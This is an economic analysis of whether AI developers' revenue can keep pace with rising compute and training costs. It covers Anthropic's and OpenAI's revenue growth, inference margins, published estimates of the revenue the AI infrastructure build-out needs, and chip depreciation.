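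Higher margins on inference reduce the revenue that a given training budget requires. To see this, write D for R&D compute spending and s for the compute needed to earn one dollar of revenue. The compute budget is then D + sR = cR + X, so

R = (D - X) / (c - s).

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent up to 19 cents per dollar of revenue on serving paying and free users. With s at 0.19, c at 0.55 and no outside capital, an R&D compute budget of $33 billion requires revenue of $92 billion, close to the base case above. The required revenue would fall to $73 billion if serving costs were 10 cents and rise to $165 billion if they were 35 cents.

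When s is larger than c, no amount of revenue is enough, because each new sale uses more compute than it pays for. Anthropic was in that position in 2025. Epoch AI inferred from press reports of a 40% gross margin that Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference compute for each dollar it earned. After its other costs, Anthropic had less than 60 cents per dollar left for compute, so investors had to cover part of the inference bill and all of the R&D.

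Dwarkesh estimates that Anthropic's margin on inference has since risen to more than 80% for Fable, one of its Claude models. At 80%, a dollar of inference compute brings in $5. He finds that if Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in a year in which its compute only tripled, and higher margins alone made up the difference, those margins would have to reach the mid-90s. At 94%, a dollar of inference compute brings in almost $17. He considers this unlikely, since a developer's margin depends on how far its models are ahead of the next best alternative. Price competition may already be having an effect. According to Nolan, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

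He thinks compute is more likely to become more expensive. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, which is about $11 per chip-hour and roughly twice the spot price. If developers bid up rents as their revenue grows, g rises while p falls, and some of the additional revenue goes to the owners of existing chips instead of paying for more compute. The table therefore probably understates the years per tenfold increase in its top rows, where revenue grows fastest.

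More outside capital can make up for missing revenue, at least for a time. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind a build-out that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its run rate was below $9 billion. Most of the borrowers are other companies, whose debt Anthropic will repay indirectly through rent. Borrowing lets a developer get compute before it could otherwise afford it, but adds a fixed cost to later years. Lenders charged 8.5% on the part of Anthropic's chip financing that had no supplier's guarantee. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion for compute at that rate and repays it in five equal yearly installments. At a c of 0.55, the loan lowers the revenue it needs in the first year by $18 billion and raises it by $4.6 billion in each of the next five.

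## How fast revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown

Training compute can keep growing at its recent pace if revenue grows about 3.5-fold a year and developers spend a constant share of it on compute. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew slightly more slowly than that in 2024, then considerably faster in 2025 and early 2026. You and Bye estimate the two companies' combined run rate as follows.

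| Date | Combined run rate | Annual growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 times |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 times |

The last growth rate, 7.5-fold over the full year, assumes that revenue keeps up the pace of its 3.5-fold rise between January and August. You and Bye already saw signs of slowing. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, to around $55 billion, and then took about four months to double again. They warn against taking these calculations literally, because the dates and amounts in the underlying reports are uncertain.

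Adding the two companies' revenue together removes the effect of customers switching between them. OpenAI reached an annual revenue run rate of $1 billion in 2023. Its run rate was $5 billion at the start of 2025 and $13 billion that August, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), and it passed $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic reached $1 billion around the start of 2025, $9 billion by the end of that year, and reportedly $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

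In early 2026, Epoch AI calculated that since each company reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic had grown about 10x a year and OpenAI about 3.4x. If those trends continued, Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year. Epoch called this extrapolation an aggressive way to forecast. Anthropic's growth had already slowed to 7x a year since July 2025, and both companies reportedly expected slower growth in 2026 than those trends implied. But Anthropic more than tripled its annualized revenue in the first three months of the year.

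### Anthropic's quarterly accounts

Many of these run rates come from press reports. Anthropic's accounts are better evidence. They show revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Booked revenue grew more than ninefold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025.

Anthropic added its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on November 2. The table uses the figures in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Revenue for the last quarter of 2025 is the annual total minus the revenue for the first nine months given in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). The figures for 2026 are unaudited.

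| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | The same growth for four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | 4.8 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | 29 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | 36 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.6 times |

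The last column compounds one quarter's growth over a year, which assumes that revenue will grow by the same percentage in each of the next three quarters. This assumption can fail badly. In the rows for early 2026, it gives 36-fold annual growth for Anthropic, which nobody expected. A popular new model, a price cut or a seasonal lull can affect a single quarter's growth, and compounding applies that effect four times.

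OpenAI's revenue reached about $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The report relies on one unnamed person, who described figures that OpenAI had shared with investors on a call. Four quarters of growth at the latest rate would multiply revenue almost fivefold. But revenue only almost tripled over the past year, so it must have grown by an average of about 25% a quarter in the previous three quarters. Growth has therefore accelerated, though one quarter is little evidence that the faster pace will last.

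Price cuts and the removal of customers who violated Anthropic's policies together explain only a small part of the drop in its revenue growth from 144% to 47%. Lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by $600 million. Without them, the same usage would have produced growth of 52%. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the customers who violated its policies, whom it cut off in August, generated 5–7% of its revenue from January to September. They probably include other AI laboratories that trained their own models on Claude's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If these customers had accounted for 7% of sales and all left on August 1, their departure would have reduced third-quarter growth by about seven percentage points.

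Competition probably mattered more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi blames Claude models that users disliked and a strong release from OpenAI, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. He expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter because he considers Anthropic's newer model, Opus 5.5, the best available. The shortage of compute may also have held back sales.

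### Sales through cloud companies

If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider that keeps $20, Anthropic books $100 as revenue and $20 as an expense. On certain sales of this kind, OpenAI would book only the $80 it receives. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on how a company views its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service.

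The method makes Anthropic look larger but doesn't change the profit on a sale. Deducting 19% for both marketing and partners' fees, more than the partners' cut alone, would still leave Anthropic with about $13.7 billion in revenue for the third quarter, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

Revenue growth rates are easier to compare than revenue totals. If cloud partners handle the same share of sales and keep the same cut each year, revenue grows equally fast whether the developer books the full price or only what it keeps. But if more customers move to cloud marketplaces, booking the full price makes revenue appear to grow faster than the amount the developer keeps.

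This difference may also explain why the estimates of OpenAI's run rate reported by several news outlets fell from about $70 billion in late September 2026 to about $50 billion in October. According to Mills, whose outlet Axios had also published the higher figure, $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a direct comparison. For this to be correct, cloud partners would have to keep $20 billion a year, or 29% of the larger total. That is a much bigger share than Anthropic's partners take, although OpenAI may sell on different terms.

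Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* gives another explanation. Investors had estimated a run rate of $40 billion in August, learned that revenue had grown by about 70%, and applied that growth to their estimate to get $68 billion. They may have started from the wrong month. Growth of 70% from a run rate of about $29 billion gives $50 billion.

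OpenAI hasn't published accounts that would show its September run rate, but its reported quarterly revenue allows a rough check. A run rate of $70 billion would mean sales of $5.8 billion in September, leaving only about $2.1 billion each for July and August out of the quarter's $10 billion. That is less than the monthly average in the second quarter. A run rate of $50 billion would leave $2.9 billion for each of those months, which is much more plausible. $50 billion is therefore the better estimate of OpenAI's annualized revenue as the company counts it.

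### Who pays

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each token, the unit of text that a model processes. Usage-based billing accounted for 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Grandhi. Anthropic also sells monthly subscriptions such as Pro and Max. *Meet the Father of Claude*, by the investment firm InterCapital, estimates that business customers supply about 85% of revenue.

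Coding is the most important use of Claude. Claude Code, an agent that writes and changes software, passed a revenue run rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026, excluding revenue from programmers who use Claude through other companies' tools. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst of Anthropic's growth.

OpenAI depends much more on consumers than Anthropic does, and many of them pay for ChatGPT by the month. It also sells to businesses and has begun to earn money from advertising. Because it is still private, it doesn't have to publish how much it earns from each source.

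Nearly 12,000 customers each spent more than $100,000 on Claude in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, and customers of this size supplied 74% of first-half revenue. About 250 spent more than $10 million. The five largest supplied roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, or about $8 billion, though none supplied more than 10%. Losing one of those five would cost Anthropic an average of about 5% of its revenue, which recent growth would replace within a month.

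Anthropic is more exposed to a general cutback because many customers have no long-term contract and can reduce their spending at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch point out. Much of its growth came from existing customers using more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers who together spent $100 a year ago now spend about $900, counting those who left or cut back. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes that this doesn't guarantee further growth. Over the same year, Anthropic's total revenue for the preceding twelve months grew about 13-fold. If the company measures both figures the same way, customers it had a year ago now supply around 70% of its revenue.

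### A temporary surge or a chain of new uses

You and Bye offer two possible explanations for the acceleration in 2026. In the first, coding agents became good enough for everyday work around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, programmers adopted them very quickly, and growth will slow once most programmers who want an agent have one.

This would resemble what happened after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, when its models were still a niche product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 took it to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024.

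In the second reading, coding agents are one in a series of new uses for AI models. Sales of a new product often follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off as the market fills up. If better models keep opening up new uses, a new curve can begin before the last one levels off, and total revenue continues to grow rapidly. The next curve could come from agents that complete large projects by themselves or from agents that do office work outside programming, but nobody knows how many such uses remain.

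The two readings differ mainly over the source of the growth. Diffusion, the spread of an existing product to more users, usually slows after a few years. Growth from better models can last as long as the models improve in ways customers will pay for. You and Bye think both have contributed, and that diffusion alone would keep revenue rising for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow.

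Anthropic's customer data offer some support for the second reading. More than half of its large customers now use both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express. These customers seem to be finding more uses for Claude, though some may only be buying the same coding help in another form. OpenAI's recent growth also came partly from agents that automate customers' work.

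Models less than six months old generated more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. This could mean that every new model creates new demand, but customers also move existing work to the latest model, in which case Anthropic has to keep releasing models just to retain its existing revenue.

The quarterly figures fit a surge on top of growth that was already fast. Anthropic grew 48% in the last quarter of 2025, much more in the next two, and 47% in the third quarter of 2026. The surge from coding agents may well have lasted only about six months, but growth then returned to its previous rate. It is too early to tell whether that rate will last. Anthropic warns investors that its growth "may not be sustainable", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, although companies selling shares routinely include such warnings.

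Other companies' histories suggest that growth at OpenAI and Anthropic will slow. You and Bye say that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. They cite the research group Exponential View, which finds that growth at traditional software companies usually levels off one or two years after they find a product that customers want. Growth at both AI developers has already gone longer than that without leveling off.

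The companies' size will eventually limit their growth. At current growth rates, OpenAI and Anthropic would match the revenue of the largest technology companies within one or two years. If their combined revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye use this calculation to show that growth must slow within that time unless AI transforms the whole economy. They don't offer it as a forecast.

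### Observed and required growth

Revenue growth of 3.5 times a year is about 37% a quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI both grew faster than this in the third quarter of 2026. Over the full year, Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, but OpenAI's grew almost threefold, slightly less than required.

More recent figures for Anthropic are weaker. Its run rate rose 25% in three months, from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. At that pace revenue would grow about 2.4 times a year, well below the required rate. The quarterly accounts don't yet show this slowdown because much of the increase in average sales from one quarter to the next took place before August. The July figure comes from press reports, so the exact rate is uncertain.

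To grow 37% in the fourth quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $23 billion. A run rate of $81 billion corresponds to $6.75 billion a month. If Anthropic earned that much in October, it would have to average about $8.2 billion a month in November and December. If sales instead kept rising at the August-to-October pace, fourth-quarter revenue would be almost $22 billion, 29% more than in the third quarter. Anthropic would still end the year with a run rate of about $94 billion, more than ten times what it had at the start.

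OpenAI may make up part of the difference. Its run rate rose from just over $40 billion in August to about $50 billion by the end of September, according to press reports. But much of its recent growth came from price cuts and new models that compete directly with Anthropic's, so some of it may have come at Anthropic's expense.

Goldman Sachs, the lead bank for Anthropic's share sale, expects Anthropic's revenue growth to slow over the next few years. It forecasts revenue of $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027, $442 billion in 2029 and more than $600 billion in 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026). Revenue would multiply by 2.6 in 2027, by about 1.8 a year in 2028 and 2029, and by 1.4 in 2030.

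Goldman's forecast for 2026 looks low. If Anthropic's sales stayed at October's level until December, Anthropic would book about $53.5 billion for the year. Goldman's forecasts for later years deserve more suspicion, since it earns fees from selling the shares. When it led SpaceX's share sale in June, it expected revenue at SpaceX's AI division to grow a hundredfold by 2030.

Even if Goldman is right, Anthropic's revenue would grow too slowly to sustain the current trend in compute. If the company spent a constant share of revenue on compute and price-performance improved 30% a year, its compute would grow about 33-fold between 2026 and 2030. On the current trend of 4.5 times a year, it would grow about 410-fold.

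## Published estimates of the revenue the AI build-out requires

The calculations so far concern one developer and its training runs, but most published estimates cover the whole AI build-out. They are based on what companies spend on chips and data centers, and they give the amount customers would have to pay to make that spending worthwhile. They range from $650 billion to $6 trillion a year, and much of that spread exists because they measure different things.

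### Cahn's two doublings

In *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026), David Cahn starts from Nvidia's projected run rate of data-center revenue. He doubles it to cover the other costs of a data center, then doubles it again to allow a 50% margin for the companies between Nvidia and the final customer. Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, has repeated this calculation since 2023.

| Date | Revenue required | Nvidia run rate implied |
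|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $200 billion | $50 billion |
| June 2024 | $600 billion | $150 billion |
| June 2025 | $840 billion | $210 billion |
| July 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $375 billion |

The $1.5 trillion is the revenue that one year's capital spending must generate from end customers over the life of the equipment. The four estimates add up to $3.1 trillion, and Cahn puts the cumulative requirement since ChatGPT's launch at roughly $3 trillion.

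Some press reports misstate Cahn's estimates. Begeek's *IA, puces, cash-flow* gives $1.5 trillion as the industry's infrastructure spending in 2026 and $3 trillion as the revenue needed to justify it. But Cahn puts the spending at about $750 billion and had already doubled it to get $1.5 trillion. In 2024, Tom's Hardware reported that AI companies would have to earn $600 billion "per year". That is correct only if they repeat the spending every year. If equipment lasts six years and companies buy the same amount each year, six years' purchases are in use at once, and each year's purchases have to earn a sixth of their lifetime revenue annually. Total annual revenue then has to equal the lifetime requirement for one year's purchases.

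The first doubling is too large for buildings and power alone, but it also has to cover chips that Nvidia doesn't make. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that IT equipment accounts for $5.6 billion of the $8.2 billion cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus, so the total is about 1.5 times the equipment cost. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), published by the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, assumes that Nvidia receives 75% of what companies spend on AI compute. Applying both figures to Nvidia's $375 billion gives about $730 billion of capital spending, close to Cahn's $750 billion.

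The 50% margin is harder to justify. In Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* (2024), the first doubling included energy. In the 2026 version, the first doubling covers only capital spending, so the cloud provider and the AI company have to pay for electricity and staff out of the 50% margin they now share. Cahn also expects his formula's estimates to be increasingly too low as memory prices rise and buyers switch to chips from Nvidia's competitors.

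### Working from cloud providers' accounts

The consulting firm Bain (2025) estimates that the world could need 200 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, and that building it would take about $500 billion of capital spending a year. Bain considers it sustainable for a cloud provider to spend one dollar on capital for every four dollars of revenue, so it calculates that this spending would require $2 trillion of revenue a year.

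Bain estimated that companies would still be $800 billion short of this amount if they moved all their on-premises IT to the cloud and spent their savings from AI on data centers. It assumed that AI would save them about 20% of their budgets for sales, marketing, customer support and R&D.

Current spending already exceeds Bain's $500 billion. At Bain's ratio, $750 billion would require $3 trillion of revenue.

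Bain's ratio of capital spending to revenue is debatable. Shipp and Beale (2026), in *What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?*, combine Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses into one average company. Its capital spending was 75–80% of revenue in 2025. Under stock analysts' consensus forecasts, that share falls to 51% by 2030, about twice Bain's ratio, and the company still earns a 17% return on invested capital that year.

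That outcome depends on the three businesses' revenue growing 34% a year, from about $280 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030. If growth averaged 22%, the return would fall to 8.7%. In the estimate's worst case, growth averages 17.8%, spending stays high and the return is 4.7%, below the cost of capital.

A growing company can sustain a higher ratio of capital spending to revenue because depreciation lags behind spending. In the consensus case, depreciation is only 32% of revenue in 2030. If revenue then stopped growing and capital spending stayed at 51% of revenue, depreciation would eventually rise to 51% too, and the operating margin would fall from about 36% to 17%. Bain's ratio is therefore a better guide to a mature industry than to the next few years.

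The highest estimate, $6 trillion a year, comes from *The trillion-dollar question behind the AI trade*, a Business Times column by an investor at the venture firm Vertex. He assumes that companies spend $750 billion on AI infrastructure every year from 2027 and that it lasts six years. By the early 2030s they would own $4.5 trillion of it and record $750 billion of depreciation a year. Other operating costs are about twice depreciation at Amazon's cloud business, and applying that ratio brings total costs to $2.25 trillion a year. Cloud providers would then need $3 trillion in revenue to earn a 25% operating margin, and the companies that sell AI applications would need $6 trillion to earn a 50% gross margin.

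This is four times Cahn's figure for the same capital spending. Cahn doubles the spending to allow for a single 50% margin for the cloud provider and the AI company together. The columnist triples the spending to include the cloud provider's operating costs, adds a third for the cloud provider's profit, and then doubles the result for the AI company.

Amazon's cost ratio is probably too high for AI data centers, where chips make up most of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $0.9 billion a year to operate, which is only about 17% of its annual depreciation if the chips last six years. Using that ratio reduces the $6 trillion figure to about $2.3 trillion. This is somewhat too low because it leaves out the cloud provider's sales force and other overheads.

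### JPMorgan's 10% return

JPMorgan estimates that a 10% return on its "modeled AI investments through 2030" would require about $650 billion of annual revenue "into perpetuity". It compares this to an extra $35 a month from every iPhone user. The estimate comes from *AI Capex – Financing the Investment Cycle*, a research report to clients dated November 10, 2025, and is quoted in Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. Bloomberg's *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025) names Tarek Hamid as the report's lead strategist.

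The $650 billion a year is surprisingly low. JPMorgan expected just over $5 trillion of investment, and a 10% return on that is about $510 billion a year. The remaining $140 billion would have to cover electricity, staff and new chips indefinitely. If two-thirds of the investment is IT equipment that lasts six years, replacing it alone costs almost $600 billion a year. J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which repeated the estimate in January 2026, gives no asset life or margin. The $650 billion makes more sense as the money left after running costs and replacements than as total sales. If so, customers would have to pay considerably more than $650 billion a year.

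In *What bubble?*, Estrada (2026) reports for Fortune that the bank has since raised its investment total from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. Raising the revenue requirement in proportion gives about $700 billion.

### The range of spending

All of these estimates depend on how much companies will spend. Goldman Sachs' baseline is spending of $765 billion in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Lee and Greenbaum start with Wall Street forecasts of Nvidia's sales and add the cost of data centers, power plants and other suppliers' chips. They call the result a scenario framework, not a forecast, and make no claim about whether customers will want the capacity.

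| Source | Total | Period | What it covers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, via Estrada | $5.5 trillion | Through 2030 | AI investment worldwide | About $1.1 trillion |
| Lee and Greenbaum | $7.6 trillion | 2026–2031 | Compute, data centers and power | About $1.3 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | $10.3 trillion | 2025–2032 | The United States only | About $1.3 trillion |

The forecasts differ much less in average yearly spending than in total spending, because the longer ones include more years of high spending. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar consensus forecast of another $5.3 trillion by 2030 for the five hyperscalers alone, though this includes spending unrelated to AI. If these forecasts are right, the $750 billion a year that Cahn and The Business Times use will soon be too low.

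### The estimates on one basis

To compare the estimates, suppose that companies spend $750 billion a year on AI infrastructure and own $4.5 trillion of it, as in the Business Times column.

| Estimate | Published figure | Annual revenue at $750 billion of yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $650 billion a year for a 10% return | About $570 billion, probably after costs |
| Cahn | $1.5 trillion over the equipment's life | $1.5 trillion from end customers |
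| Bain | $2 trillion a year | $3 trillion for cloud providers |
| The Business Times | $6 trillion a year | $3 trillion for cloud providers, $6 trillion from end customers |

The Business Times puts current Western AI revenue at about $200 billion a year. That revenue would have to grow more than sevenfold to reach even Cahn's figure.

Asset life has no effect on the last column for Cahn, Bain or The Business Times. If companies spend $750 billion every year, annual depreciation eventually reaches $750 billion whether equipment lasts three years or seven. A longer life gives companies more working capacity for the same money. Asset life does affect how much a given data center has to earn.

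### What one gigawatt has to earn

At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, of which $28 billion goes to IT equipment and $13 billion to buildings and power. Let r be the required annual return and L the life of an asset in years. Each dollar invested then has to bring in

a = r / (1 - (1 + r)^-L)

dollars a year, as with a mortgage that the borrower repays in equal installments. If q is the share of customers' payments that the AI company keeps for salaries, other costs and profit, the required revenue per year is

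R = (28 × a(IT) + 13 × a(buildings) + 0.9) / (1 - q),

in billions of dollars, with Epoch AI's $0.9 billion for operating the site.

The base case uses a 10% return, five years for the IT equipment, 20 years for the buildings and power, and a q of 50%. The data center then costs $9.8 billion a year, and customers have to pay the AI company $19.6 billion a year. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

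| Case | Revenue required per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Base case | $19.6 billion |
| IT equipment lasts 3 years | $27.4 billion |
| IT equipment lasts 7 years | $16.4 billion |
| AI company keeps 30% | $14.0 billion |
| AI company keeps 70% | $32.7 billion |
| Required return of 5% | $16.8 billion |
| Required return of 15% | $22.7 billion |
| All three inputs favorable | $9.7 billion |
| All three inputs unfavorable | $50.8 billion |

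Over these ranges, the margin affects the result most and the required return affects it least. The most and least favorable combinations differ by a factor of five. At the base-case rate, $4.5 trillion of infrastructure would have to earn about $2.2 trillion a year, more than Cahn's estimate but much less than the $6 trillion.

An AI company's gross margin is the wrong value for q because it leaves out the cost of training. Anthropic's gross margin is about 85%, which would put the required revenue at $65 billion per gigawatt. But compute of all kinds took 58% of its third-quarter revenue, which corresponds to a q of 42%, fairly close to the 50% in the base case.

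### How long chips keep earning

The useful life of chips is the most disputed input. Microsoft and Google depreciate their servers over six years, while Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips every year. Lee and Greenbaum tested lives from three to seven years and found that this assumption affects total investment more than any other, because operators replace chips several times during the life of a building. In their example, an owner writes off a $50,000 chip over five years. If a better generation makes the chip uneconomic after three years, the owner still has $20,000 of cost on its books and no income from the chip to cover it.

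Cahn predicted rapid obsolescence in 2024. Nvidia had announced a chip with 2.5 times the H100's performance for 25% more money, or twice the performance per dollar, and he thought investors were overestimating what an H100 would be worth in three or four years. Rental prices haven't supported his prediction so far, as H100 rents rose in early 2026, more than three years after the chip's launch. Lee and Greenbaum consider rents for the H100 and the still older A100 high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. They describe operators using new chips for training and moving old ones to less demanding work, such as some inference.

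They also concede that today's rents may only reflect a shortage. A chip that earns well during a shortage may earn very little once supply catches up. The H100's record so far is therefore weak evidence of what chips bought in 2026 will earn in 2029, when they will be three years old and the market may be very different.

The number of years a chip runs is also an incomplete measure, because its rent can fall long before its owner switches it off. Electricity and other operating costs are a small part of the total cost, so an old chip is worth running even at a low rent. Suppose compute per dollar improves by 30% a year and rents fall accordingly, by 23% a year. To return 10% a year over five years, the $28 billion of IT equipment in the example would have to earn $11.1 billion in its first year, compared with $7.4 billion at a constant rent. The $11.1 billion is about what the equipment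 would have to earn each year at a constant rent if it lasted only three years. An accounting life of five or six years can therefore be accurate and still lead to an underestimate of the revenue needed early on.

### Older products and other uses

Companies also earn money from AI that doesn't appear as AI revenue. Better recommendations can increase advertising sales, and a software company can raise the price of an office suite after adding an assistant. J.P. Morgan Asset Management notes that hyperscalers have already benefited indirectly through higher demand for cloud services.

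Cahn anticipated part of this objection. His first estimate of the shortfall credited Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta with $10 billion each in new AI revenue per year, and six other companies with $5 billion each. That $70 billion was generous at the time, and he still found a gap of $125 billion in 2023 and $500 billion in 2024. Adding cloud sales to AI revenue would count some money twice, because part of Google's cloud revenue comes from Anthropic, which pays it out of its own sales. Gains in advertising support the objection better, but it is hard to tell how much of them AI caused.

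Some AI revenue also replaces other sales. Businesses that pay for AI out of their existing software budgets may buy less of something else, possibly from the same cloud companies. Bain's calculation relies heavily on such transfers because it assumes companies redirect all their spending on in-house IT.

The other objection is that hyperscalers also buy ordinary servers, storage and warehouses. Shipp and Beale put the AI share of capital spending at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet at 60–75% in 2025. Applying that share to all of Cahn's $750 billion would lower his result to between $0.9 trillion and $1.1 trillion. But his main calculation largely avoids the problem, because it starts from Nvidia's data-center sales and reaches $1.5 trillion without counting ordinary servers. The Business Times had already subtracted a quarter of the expected $1 trillion for other uses.

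Cahn's critics also compared data centers to railroads, which gained passengers and freight after their builders had gone bankrupt. He agrees that the infrastructure will be useful but doubts that its first investors will profit. A railroad can be the only line between two cities, but computing power is close to a commodity, so competition tends to push its price down toward operating cost. The 2026 shortage has given chip owners more pricing power than he expected, at least for now.

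### How much work AI would have to do

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, considers only frontier training. On current trends, a cluster for the largest models of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, while the amortized cost of developing each model would be in the billions. Epoch AI argues that such an investment makes sense if AI can speed up a meaningful fraction of remote work. AI that raised productivity across the economy would be worth trillions of dollars. If developers' revenue kept tripling, it would pass hundreds of billions of dollars a year before 2030.

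Paying for a single developer's cluster requires much less revenue than paying for the whole build-out. With the base-case inputs above, a developer would need about $96 billion of annual revenue to pay for a $200 billion cluster, or roughly twice that if it spent another $200 billion on compute to serve customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together already have an annual revenue run rate of about $130 billion.

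Epoch AI's argument is weaker when applied to all AI infrastructure, because an AI company collects only part of the value it creates. Bank of America estimates that employers worldwide pay $18.6 trillion a year in wages for seven white-collar functions and that AI agents will do a tenth of this work by 2030, according to The Business Times. The bank expects the companies that sell these agents to collect only 8% of the work's value, or about $155 billion a year. Employers have little reason to switch unless an agent costs much less than the people it replaces.

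An 8% share may be too pessimistic. But to earn Cahn's $1.5 trillion from a tenth of that work, AI companies would have to collect 80% of its value, which employers would be very unlikely to accept. If AI companies could collect 20%, agents would have to do about 40% of the work in those seven functions to earn the same amount.

Customers may also pay for things that no employee does today. Kantrowitz's *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?* quotes Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who thinks skeptics "lack the creativity" to imagine returns beyond coding subscriptions and charges per token. The Business Times columnist partly agrees. He doubts that subscriptions and automated office work can cover the cost, but is more hopeful about problems such as cancer treatment, where a drugmaker would pay for as much compute as it took to find a cure.

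## Whether a larger model earns back its training cost

A developer can lose money every year even if each of its models earns more than it cost to train. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained how on the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025. In his example, a company trains a $100 million model in 2023, a $1 billion model in 2024 and a $10 billion model in 2025. Each model brings in twice its training cost the year after it is trained.

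| Year | Revenue | Training cost | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | Loss of $100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million from the 2023 model | $1 billion | Loss of $800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion from the 2024 model | $10 billion | Loss of $8 billion |

The 2023 model made a $100 million profit and the 2024 model a $1 billion profit, while the company's losses grew about tenfold a year. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* quotes Amodei as saying in another interview, "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year."

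Suppose a model earns v dollars of gross profit (revenue minus the cost of inference) over its sales life for each dollar spent on developing it, and each new model costs k times as much to develop as the last. A model pays for itself if v is greater than 1, but the company makes money only if v is greater than k, because it is already paying for the model's successor. In Amodei's example, v is 2 and k is 10. If development cost stopped growing, k would fall to 1 and the company would become profitable immediately.

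Amodei called the example "cartoonish" and left the cost of inference out of it. When Collison suggested that models pay back their cost in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to make a specific claim. Whether real models behave like those in the example depends on how much revenue is left after paying for inference, how long a model sells, and how much research its cost includes.

### Inference margins

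If inference takes half of revenue, the models in the example only break even. Anthropic's 2024 margin was far worse, at minus 94%, according to press reports cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). That means Anthropic spent $1.94 on servers for each dollar it earned. At that margin, a model with $200 million in revenue would have added $188 million to the company's losses and paid back none of its training cost.

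Anthropic expected its margin to reach 50% in 2025 and 77% by 2028. The actual margin was 12% in the first half of 2025 and 85% in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At 85%, the first model in Amodei's example would earn a gross profit of $170 million, or $70 million more than it cost to train. Subtracting partners' fees and marketing would reduce the surplus to $32 million.

The 85% may be unusually high because the shortage of compute left Anthropic with little idle capacity to pay for. The company warns investors that margins may shrink if new hardware arrives before the revenue to support it.

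### The economics of GPT-5

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested the argument on OpenAI's GPT-5. They counted everything OpenAI sold between the releases of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and GPT-5.2 on December 11, because OpenAI's finances are known only for the company as a whole. They drew on press reports and OpenAI's statements, and in March 2026 they raised their estimate of inference costs after receiving new information.

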